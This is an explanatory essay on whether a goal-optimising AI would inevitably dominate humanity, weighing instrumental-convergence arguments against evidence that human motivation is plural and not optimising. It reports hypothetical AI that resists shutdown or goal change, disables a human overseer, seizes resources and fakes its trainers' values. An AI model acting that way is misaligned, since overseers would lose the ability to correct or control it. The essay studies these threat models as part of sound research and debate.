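# Would a goal-optimising AI inevitably dominate humanity, when human goals are arbitrary and not unified?

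## What the question asks and the terms it depends on

Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 2000s about whether an AI much more capable than people, working steadily towards some goal, would eventually take control of the future from humanity. Some think this outcome is close to certain unless people find a way to prevent it. Others think the prediction rests on a mistake about what intelligence is.

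Those who expect a goal-optimising AI to take over reason from what pursuing a goal would require. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and fewer people able to switch you off, so a system that is good enough at finding means to its ends should work this out too. Those who doubt it reason from the behaviour of people, the most intelligent creatures anyone has been able to study. People have many goals, change them, forget them and pursue them half-heartedly, and very few clever people try to rule the world. Much of the disagreement comes from a few words that each camp uses slightly differently.

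### Goals, and how closely an agent follows them

An agent here is any person or machine that chooses between actions. Its final goals are what it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it pursues because they help with a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that nobody has a "drive" to fill in a tax return, yet most people do it because the trouble from not doing it would interfere with so many of their other goals. Some things can be a goal of either kind. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, while a machine might not, but still have reason to keep running so that it can work towards its final goal.

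An agent is goal-directed to the degree that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a range from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a machine that would keep your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Humans are somewhere in between. Near the low end, Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house perfectly well using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The robot never looks for a new way to tidy, and nothing in it pushes it to. Grace also doubts that a single scale captures goal-directedness, since a tendency to make oneself more consistent may be a different trait from already being consistent.

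Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a language model achieves on a task with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. Suppose random moves build a tower 2 blocks high, full use of the model's abilities would build one 10 blocks high, and the model builds one 6 blocks high. Its score is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.5. This measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a task someone gave it, which doesn't show that it has goals of its own. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute a goal to something when doing so helps to predict what it does. It defines a measure relative to a particular utility function (a term explained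 below).

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because it is hard to tell one goal from another, more finely specified goal. For example, a robot that aims to deliver parcels might behave the same for years as one that aims to deliver parcels without crossing lawns, until a lawn lies on the only route. This seems a serious difficulty for forecasting what a machine will do in an untested situation, but less of an obstacle to saying that a chess program is more goal-directed than a rock.

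### Utility functions and optimisers

An optimiser is an agent that reliably picks the available action that scores best by its goals. Decision theorists make "scores best" precise with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number called its utility. They can then describe the agent as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over the action's possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility.

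The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff has an expected utility of (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4. If you would be just as happy with a certain trip to Bangkok as with a ticket in this lottery, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 for you. You should therefore choose the lottery if the chance of Cardiff rises to 4/5, and Bangkok if it falls to 3/5.

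The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, for an expected utility of 4. Taking the umbrella is therefore the better choice. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, the outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving it at home would be better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. For the same reason, we could not work out what risks an AI system would take to gain control just from knowing that it would rank "in control" above "not in control".

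A utility function need not be selfish. A parent who would die to save a child can have one. The numbers describe the agent's preferences and need not exist inside its head. But the preferences must not be circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They must also be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or regards them as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether everyone can meet this condition, using the example of a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone who neither prefers one of these outcomes nor regards them as equally good has incomplete preferences, which no single utility function can capture.

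No physical system is a perfect optimiser in this sense, because checking every action against every possible result would take more computation than any machine could do. As Grace puts it, "We are all pseudo-agents, at best." In practice, people who argue about optimisers mean systems that come close, and part of their dispute is how close a system must come to be dangerous.

A related term is "consequentialist agent", meaning an agent that judges actions only by their outcomes. "Consequentialist" usually refers to a moral theory, but here it describes how an agent chooses, whatever its morals. A person who won't break a promise, even to prevent two other people from breaking theirs, is not choosing this way. The boundary is a little blurry, because one can always count "I broke a promise" as an outcome.

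### Power and dominance

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says an agent gains power when it becomes able to produce a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Survival counts towards power on this account because a living agent can do nothing, as a dead one must, but can also act. Money and information count too. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No real agent will have that, though Tarsney thinks one might get close enough for it to matter.

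This definition doesn't require anyone to lose out. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would accept any other topping one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

Dominance is narrower and worse than power. It is a lasting state in which AI systems, not humans, decide how the future goes, regardless of what humans want. An AI system that manages an enormous budget but that its owners can still switch off has power without dominance. Dominance does not require human extinction, malice, or a single machine. One form would be what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world by itself. Another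 would be many AI systems that together left people with no say. Dominance might also come about without any system seeking it, if people handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back, but that route does not depend on what optimisers do.

### What it means to call human goals arbitrary and not unified

Calling human goals arbitrary means that they are products of evolution, culture and upbringing, and that nobody arrived at them by reasoning alone. It does not mean that they are random or silly. Bostrom lists concerns one would expect in any evolved creature, such as food, injury, predators and offspring, and adds some motives of social species, including loyalty to the group, resentment of free-riders and perhaps a concern with reputation. A different history would have produced different concerns. This account draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone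 never move anyone to act, so some desire must already be present.

Not every philosopher agrees that goals are arbitrary. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational however well the man plans. If Parfit is right, reason rules out at least some goals, and "arbitrary" is slightly too strong. Bostrom replies that the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. This is enough for his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis also makes a machine's goals arbitrary in much the same way as ours, whether the machine counts grains of sand or cures diseases. So arbitrariness alone does little to separate humans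 from AI, and the comparison depends mostly on the claim that human goals are not unified.

That claim has two senses, one of which concerns a single person. Most people have plural motivation, meaning several final goals, habits and constraints that they did not derive from any one objective. These also change. Bostrom notes that someone who does not yet care much about children may decide to have a child, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Grace suggests that the same person, thinking hard about what she values, could reach quite different conclusions depending on accidental features of how the thinking went. Moral philosophers have a related debate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes, about whether there are several basic values or one "supervalue" behind them all. That debate is about what is valuable rather than what motivates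 people, so someone convinced that only happiness matters could still be motivated by other things.

The other sense concerns differences between people. Grace thinks that humans would probably still disagree in their values after any amount of reflection, so "human values" covers a region rather than a single point. People can also clash when their goals don't contradict each other. In her example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if the energy for painting and cutting is limited, they still compete for it.

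Goals can be unified in one of the two senses but not the other. If every member of a parliament is single-mindedly devoted to a different cause, each member's goals are unified, but the parliament's are not. The reverse is true of a village where everyone is torn between the same two wishes, because the villagers share the same goals but each has an inner conflict.

### The four steps that "inevitably" needs

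To get from a capable AI system to dominance by way of its goals, someone has to establish four things:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will be an optimiser.
2. Optimisers have reason to seek power.
3. They will seek it to the point of disempowering humanity.
4. They will succeed.

Grace's outline divides the argument into three parts, and a well-known version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has six premises. This report uses the four steps above because they match the points where the two camps disagree.

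The opening step mixes two claims. One is that competence itself makes a system an optimiser, so that nobody could build a competent system that wasn't one. The other is that people will choose to build optimisers because they are useful. Tarsney regards the first as an open question but thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems, since a program that carries out complicated plans unaided can replace human labour. Even a good forecast of what companies will do is a weaker basis for the word "inevitably" than a fact about the nature of intelligence would be.

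Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different final goals share certain instrumental goals, goes in one sentence from what would help an agent to what it is likely to pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates these two claims and adds a third, about how far the agent would go in that pursuit. An agent can have a reason to do something but stronger reasons not to, and it can want a fair amount of power without wanting all of it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even robbing a bank would fall far short of seeking permanent control over humanity.

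Step 4 depends on both the machine and its opposition. An agent could want total control and fail to get it because other agents stop it or because the world is harder to control than it expected.

The conclusion is inevitable only if all four steps hold without exception, but it is likely enough to worry about if they are fairly probable. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, assigns substantial probability to each premise in its own version of the argument, without claiming that any is certain, and treats whether the argument succeeds as a quantitative question. So an objection showing that one step fails in some cases refutes the claim of inevitability, but may leave much of the danger.

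### Three uses of the fact that human goals are plural

People appeal to the disunity of human goals for quite different purposes, sometimes within the same conversation.

Sceptics argue that an intelligent mind need not be an optimiser, because humans are intelligent but are not optimisers, or at least not very good ones. This objection to step 1 draws mainly on the disunity of goals within a single person. It can prove that such minds are possible, but not that much more capable minds would stay that way or that anyone would choose to build them that way.

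Those who fear AI often treat the same fact as a weakness. A machine with one objective would face billions of people who cannot agree on whether to switch it off, and it might turn some of them against others. This argument supports step 4 and relies mostly on disunity between people.

A third use comes from human history. People largely decide what happens to the other animals on Earth, and they reached that position without a shared goal or a plan. Individuals made slightly better tools or travelled slightly further than their parents had, for their own reasons. If a species can come to dominate others in this way, dominance does not require unity of purpose. Human disunity then looks like less of a handicap, but showing that AI systems are muddled and divided would not by itself show that they are safe. Anyone who thinks that people took over the planet while divided, and also that they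 are too divided to resist a single-minded machine, needs to explain how the two cases differ.

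## The case that optimising toward goals leads to dominance

People who expect an optimiser to take control usually start from a goal that sounds harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would try to stop people turning it off. He called this and similar tendencies "drives", meaning that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have them unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

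The chess robot in Omohundro's example is already an optimiser. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, he defines an intelligent system as any program that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He also thinks that capable systems would turn themselves into optimisers, because others could exploit any inconsistency in their choices, but the chess argument doesn't depend on that.

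### From a chess goal to four instrumental goals

If the robot understands that it is a machine people can switch off, it has a reason to stop them from doing so, because it can't play chess once it is off. It has this reason even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro makes this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). Bostrom points out that the reason exists only if the robot's goal concerns the future. The robot also need not protect any particular machine, since a program that can copy itself could let one copy be switched off if the others will carry on playing. Omohundro expects the robot to break into other computers to make such copies.

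The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. Suppose its programmers plan to make it play draughts instead. It can judge this plan only by its current goal, and by that standard a future full of draughts is bad. In some unusual cases, though, an agent has a reason to change its own goals. Omohundro describes an agent that adopts a desire for costly revenge and lets others see it, so that they will be afraid to harm it. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals.

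Resources help the robot too, since more computing power lets it consider more moves and money buys computing power. Omohundro also lists space, time, matter and energy as useful resources. His *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) concludes that if others hold the resources, such systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

Finally, the robot would only have to improve its algorithm once to play every later game better. A mistake in changing its own code might damage its goal, so Omohundro expects it to study itself carefully first. He doubts that designers could prevent such changes by making the robot feel a kind of revulsion at altering itself, because it might build another program to do the work.

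None of this shows how far the robot would go. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal could keep using more resources, and gives the example of one that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will carry on as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

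Those conditions are demanding. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to gather and use resources may often find that acquiring them isn't worth the effort. Gaining more intelligence may not be worth it either. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom's strongest claims are about a singleton with advanced technology, for which getting more resources would keep getting easier.

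### Where human interests come in

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the conflict with humans with a robot that fetches coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) quotes his remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a later argument with other AI researchers in which he turned this into a small decision problem. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch it off before it gets there, and it has a button that switches off the human.

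Suppose the reward is 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human will intervene. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button. It would do the same if the chance were one in a million. As Russell says, the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on assuming that the robot places no value on the human and loses nothing by pressing the button. If pressing carried a 2% chance of breaking the robot, the expected reward from pressing would be 0.98, and the robot would do better to leave the human alone.

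Russell's preferred remedy is to build robots that are uncertain about what people want. In the off-switch game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose it estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the human. Acting at once has an expected value of 1, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 5 if she permits the action only when it would be good for her. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, provided that the human is not too irrational. Since this robot is still an optimiser, resistance to being switched off doesn't follow from optimising alone, but also depends on the robot's objective and on whether it allows for the possibility that the human might know better.

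A person who can switch off a goal-optimising AI is an obstacle to its goal. People are also made of matter and live on land that it could use for something else. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI, take the argument furthest in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a superintelligence that cares about many strange things, whether a hundred or ten million, none of which is best achieved by keeping today's humans happy and free. It wants to survive, expand and avoid sharing, though it has no particular wish to see us gone.

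Even if humans could never defeat a superintelligence themselves, they would still be a problem for it, because they might build another one that could. It can't control when that happens, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it might act before it is ready. It would also prefer quick plans that leave few decisions to anyone else, since every extra decision is a chance for something to go wrong. That preference is close to a preference for dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a balance between several superintelligences would protect us either, because a coalition that had agreed how to divide everything up would not want newcomers asking for a share.

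Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia, argues that a goal-optimising AI would take power only if that beat every other way of reaching its goal, including honest trade. Similarly, you wouldn't pay $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco if someone else was selling one for $400, even if paying $20,000 was better than not going. The article suggests that an unopposed superintelligence could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by converting all the matter it could reach, and that there seems to be no way to make that many while respecting property rights. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that people don't negotiate with wild animals before destroying their habitats.

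This argument depends on how capable the machine is. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates because it benefits would stop as soon as it expected to do better by destroying us. But a machine only slightly more capable than the people around it might lose more by fighting them than by paying for its electricity. Bostrom also says that when other agents have similar power, the machine's reasons for acting become more complicated in ways that nobody fully understands.

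### Why a strange goal would not hold a machine back

According to the orthogonality thesis, there is no contradiction in something much cleverer than us devoting itself to paperclips or the digits of pi, though many people find this hard to believe. Skill at prediction and planning works in much the same way whatever the goal is. A route-planning program can find the quickest way to an empty field as easily as the quickest way to a hospital. A machine that could organise the eradication of malaria could probably also organise the conversion of a continent into paperclips, since both jobs involve a lot of logistics and possible opposition from people.

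Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view of motivation, because even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have desires strong enough to override them.

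*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. The objection seems right about the thesis itself, since Bostrom claims only that most combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible. But he also thinks that a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build into an AI than human values.

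The argument for disaster therefore also depends on how AI systems are built. Developers train them instead of writing goals into them, and cannot yet reliably control which goals result. 80,000 Hours describes a program trained to win a simple video game race in which a shiny coin always lay along the way. When the coin appeared away from the shortest route, the program kept veering towards it and sometimes lost. This is decent evidence that training can produce the wrong goal, but weaker evidence about how far wrong a much more capable system's goals would be. 80,000 Hours thinks that a system trained on human data might end up with loosely human goals, such as knowledge, play and learning new skills, and that even these could lead it to seek power.

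### Whether an intelligent machine would reconsider its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. When we imagine a machine escaping human control, we give it general intelligence, like ours but greater, but when we imagine it devoted to paperclips, we give it only instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal but never examines the goal. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine with general intelligence would be out of our control, and that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal. They deny that these two claims together establish a threat to humanity's existence, because each is about a different kind of intelligence.

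An ordinary chess program plays far better than any human and threatens nobody, because it processes only what happens on the board. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it can also think about things outside the game, such as electricity supplies and its opponents' weaknesses. But people who can think outside a game often also reconsider whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go which realises that it cannot win if it is switched off. They ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

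The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI could consider changing its goal, but would reject the idea. He describes a paperclip-maximising AI that considers whether it should care about ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't change.

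The Go program is in a similar position when it evaluates the claim that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the claim may well be false, and greater intelligence would then make the program less likely to accept it. If "bad" refers to human suffering, the program can classify the claim as true without this affecting what it does.

Häggström thinks such a machine would give up its goal only in unusual situations. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it comes across, but offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ if the paperclip maximiser becomes a conservationist. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

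He concedes that his reply fails if there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out. He also admits some circularity, since he assumes from the start that a very intelligent agent can have a stable final goal. Even if the machine did act on moral facts, we might not like the result. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion.

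Häggström's reply seems convincing for an agent with one clear goal, but less so for an agent whose goals conflict, because that agent has no single standard for judging them. Müller and Cannon point out that people often start reflecting on their goals when they have to decide which of two matters more. Häggström regards human flexibility as a symptom of confusion about what we really want, although he grants that we may not have final goals at all. If there is nothing definite for us to be confused about, revising our goals may just be how minds like ours work, and we would need a separate argument that a more capable mind would work differently.

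### Why people would build an optimiser

The main reason to build AI that pursues goals, as Tarsney also thinks, is that it would be useful. A program that can do several months of a software engineer's work is worth far more than one that can do ten minutes of it. Giving a program a goal, such as making a website better for its users, is also easier than listing every step. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies are already building systems that carry out longer and longer tasks, and that OpenAI has spoken openly of systems that can "join the workforce".

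Training that rewards success on long tasks is likely to favour planning and persistence. To write a large program without help, a system has to envisage the finished product, break the work into steps and deal with problems. It also has to understand its own situation, or a person will need to step in whenever it meets an obstacle. Arbital describes how a system could also learn to acquire computing power without working out why it helps. If the system achieves more whenever it has more computing power, training may reinforce whatever behaviour got it the extra power.

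Most of the commercial pressure is for systems that finish tasks. A system that spends three months building an online shop needs a goal that lasts three months, and its customer doesn't need it to keep pursuing that goal afterwards. For the argument to work, some systems must acquire more open-ended goals. This might happen by accident in training, or because someone asks for it, for example by telling an AI chief executive to improve a company's long-term performance.

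### What the case assumes about agents

The writers above put the argument in different ways, but to get from a goal to dominance they need a machine that:

- chooses actions by their expected outcomes, and is good enough at this to find plans that people would miss;
- has at least one goal that reaches into the future and that more resources would keep serving better;
- keeps this goal when it reflects on it;
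- understands that it is part of the world, and that people can switch it off or change it;
- can gain power at a lower cost than the power is worth to it;
- has no other goal or constraint strong enough to rule out taking power from humans.

The exact goal matters too. Omohundro says that if a chess robot's goal were to increase its internal count of wins, it could change the count and stop playing. His argument about chess depends on the robot's goal being to win actual games.

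The machine doesn't need emotions, an evolutionary history or a separate drive for power to seek power. It would seek power as a means to its goal, so it would give power up whenever that served the goal better, as a chess program will sacrifice a pawn to get checkmate.

The claim about instrumental goals also holds only for most goals. If you value a particular oak tree for its own sake, you won't cut it down for timber, however useful timber is for most purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, but think one built with current methods probably wouldn't. Omohundro is more hopeful. In 2016 he had seen no evidence that giving AI systems safe goals would be extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

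Omohundro thinks the same reasoning applies to anything that pursues a goal, including companies, insect hives and human beings. If so, people have much the same reasons as the chess robot to gather power and protect their goals. Bostrom notes that people usually seek far more resources than they need to live on, often to gain status or friends, but that they also often seem happy to let their values drift, which a good optimiser would rarely allow.

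## The case from human motivation: plural, unstable and not optimising

People who doubt that a clever machine would take over often start from the minds they know best. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Humans are the most capable general intelligence that anyone has studied at length.
2. Human motivation is plural, changes over time and mostly isn't optimised.
3. So high intelligence does not imply optimisation.
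4. The case for dominance therefore describes a kind of agent that nobody has met.

The first two claims support the third. The fourth is roughly true. A chess program comes close to being an optimiser, but only at chess, and an agent that was both single-minded and good at everything would be new. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because machines that can hold a conversation were also new until recently.

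The argument therefore depends mostly on the second claim, which psychologists and economists have been testing for more than fifty years. Their results are more mixed than either side tends to assume.

### The wish to dominate as an evolved trait

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive, so he argues that human reasoning is tied to a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources, but that a designed mind need not have that desire. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker suggests that such a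 mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an old comic strip, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case from other intelligent animals in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

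The elephant example supports both sides. LeCun and Zador also report that male elephants often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate, so the behaviour appears in the sex that benefits from it. Natural selection produced that behaviour over many generations, but proponents of the case for dominance argue that a good enough planner could work out the benefits for itself. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off without any drive to dominate. So even if machines lack our evolved appetite for power, they might still seek dominance as a means to other goals.

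Pinker's claim that goals come from outside intelligence is also very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Pinker's opponents rely on. Pinker concludes that a brilliant machine need not want to rule, while Bostrom concludes that it need not care about us. *The selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that an intelligent system might have no aims and do nothing.

Pinker also argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so nobody could build a superbly intelligent machine and forget to include this ability. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his remark that a system that "monomaniacally pursued one goal", and was oblivious to all others, would be "artificially stupid".

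This treats two abilities as one. A machine could know what its owner wants without acting on it, like the Go program in Häggström's reply, and Pinker has already said that intelligence doesn't supply goals. Skill at balancing goals doesn't help if the machine gives weight to only one of them.

Pinker's remaining claim is about engineering, and it is reasonable. He expects engineers to develop AI gradually, as they do other technology, designing it to satisfy many conditions at once and testing it before anyone relies on it. How reassuring this is depends on how fast the technology advances and how well its makers control it. In 2015 he described progress as "hype-defyingly slow", and in 2018 he knew of no projects to build a general AI. Several companies now say they are building one.

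### Competence without much optimising

Grace's objections do not depend on how people came to want power. She uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a full utility maximiser, and "weak pseudo-agent" for one that is even less like a maximiser than a human is. Her house-tidying robot, with its thousands of reflexes, is a weak pseudo-agent. She suspects that machines like this could do a great deal of useful work.

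She also gives a commercial reason to build them. If a powerful optimiser tends to wreck whatever its owner forgot to mention, weaker versions would cause smaller upsets of the same sort, and customers would notice. Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unforeseen ways. The amount of goal-directedness that sells best would therefore be below the maximum. Grace admits that it would probably still be more than is good for society, because some of the damage would fall on people other than the buyer.

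Her argument seems strongest against the idea that there is market demand for unlimited optimisation. It is weaker if a system's faults stay hidden until it is powerful, since customers can't avoid faults they haven't seen.

A goal's time horizon matters too. As Grace points out, someone who cares mainly about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time raising money to invest in better chess. An agent that tries to make its preferences consistent may also fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones.

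Jason Crawford (2023) makes a related economic argument about how hard a machine would pursue its goal. He accepts that a machine can't fetch coffee if it's dead, but denies that every plan for fetching coffee needs armed guards. He thinks an innocent goal becomes dangerous only under extreme pressure to optimise, as when a machine whose job is to keep a button pressed uses up another star to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Nobody would pay for that, he argues, and people have reason to build systems that take return on investment into account instead. Even a real paperclip factory would stop before it flooded the market.

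But a machine that compares costs with returns is still optimising. Its goal is now profit instead of paperclips, and companies rarely decide that they have enough profit. Crawford is more persuasive when he recommends that resource limits apply to everything an advanced system does, and that nobody give it an unbounded goal. This would help if developers could enforce such limits. He also discusses the worry that a mildly optimising machine might build a ruthless one to do its work, but dismisses it as speculation piled on speculation. That is a fair objection to how likely the scenario is, but it doesn't rule the scenario out.

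### How one criterion produced many drives

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, which is about as close to a single criterion as nature gets. Yet hardly anyone wants to maximise their descendants. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker lists comfort, curiosity, reputation, power and the well-being of loved ones among the goals that selection built into us.

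An animal that wanted only descendants would have to work out how eating a berry today would affect the number of its great-grandchildren, and it would get almost no feedback before it died. Hunger, lust and fear of heights are much easier to act on, and for most of our ancestors, acting on them had much the same result. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby writes that evolution packed the human mind with "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics". In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2023), he argues that anyone who wants to build human-like intelligence should study these evolved programs first.

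Human drives are separate from the reproductive success they were selected for, so acting on them can fail to promote it. People use contraception, and they eat more sugar than is good for them now that it is cheap.

Shard theory, developed by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives learning a larger role. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences "shards". Suppose you tell a joke, your friend smiles, and your brain's reward system responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, making them more likely in similar situations. After many such episodes you have something like a friendship shard, which influences your decisions when friends are around or when you are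 planning a weekend.

Several shards can be active at once. A child who sees a carton of juice on a friend's table may have one shard that favours plans that lead to juice and another that favours keeping the friend. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding, with the child's brain settling on a plan that attracts enough support overall. Their account has no master goal that the shards serve.

Twin studies find that political attitudes and many other traits are partly heritable, which may seem to conflict with a theory based on learning. Turner answers that genes can affect how the brain learns without specifying each value. A bigger problem is that "shard" has no definition precise enough to let someone count shards in a brain or a neural network, so the theory can be made to fit almost any behaviour after the event.

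The theory matters here because developers also train AI systems by reinforcing what works. In an interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asks whether superhuman AI will look like ruthless utility optimisation or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". If reinforcement tends to produce such a mishmash in brains, it might also do so in AI systems.

Grace gives another reason to expect human-like results. If people learn many of their values from examples, an AI trained on plenty of human examples might end up no further from a typical person than people are from one another. Image generators, which also learn from examples, almost never leave the nose off a face. She makes an exception for a system that learns to fake the values its trainers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

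Human evolution therefore partly supports each camp. Selection for one criterion can produce a creature with many drives and no single goal, which supports the sceptics. But humans also use their intelligence to defeat that criterion, for example through contraception, which suggests that training may not give a machine exactly the goals its developers intended.

### Whether people's preferences go in circles

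If people don't optimise, this should show up in their choices. One sign would be circular preferences, which break the rule economists call transitivity.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to get people to break this rule by having them choose between pairs of gambles. The first of the five gambles offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The players saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which made the chances in neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Tversky expected them to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, where the difference was obvious. Someone who does both prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, yet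 prefers the last to the first.

Tversky tested eight students, chosen from eighteen because a preliminary session suggested they might show circular preferences. They made each comparison twenty times, and most of them showed the circular pattern. Because the students were selected this way, the experiment doesn't show that people usually have circular preferences, only that some people do when given a carefully designed set of options.

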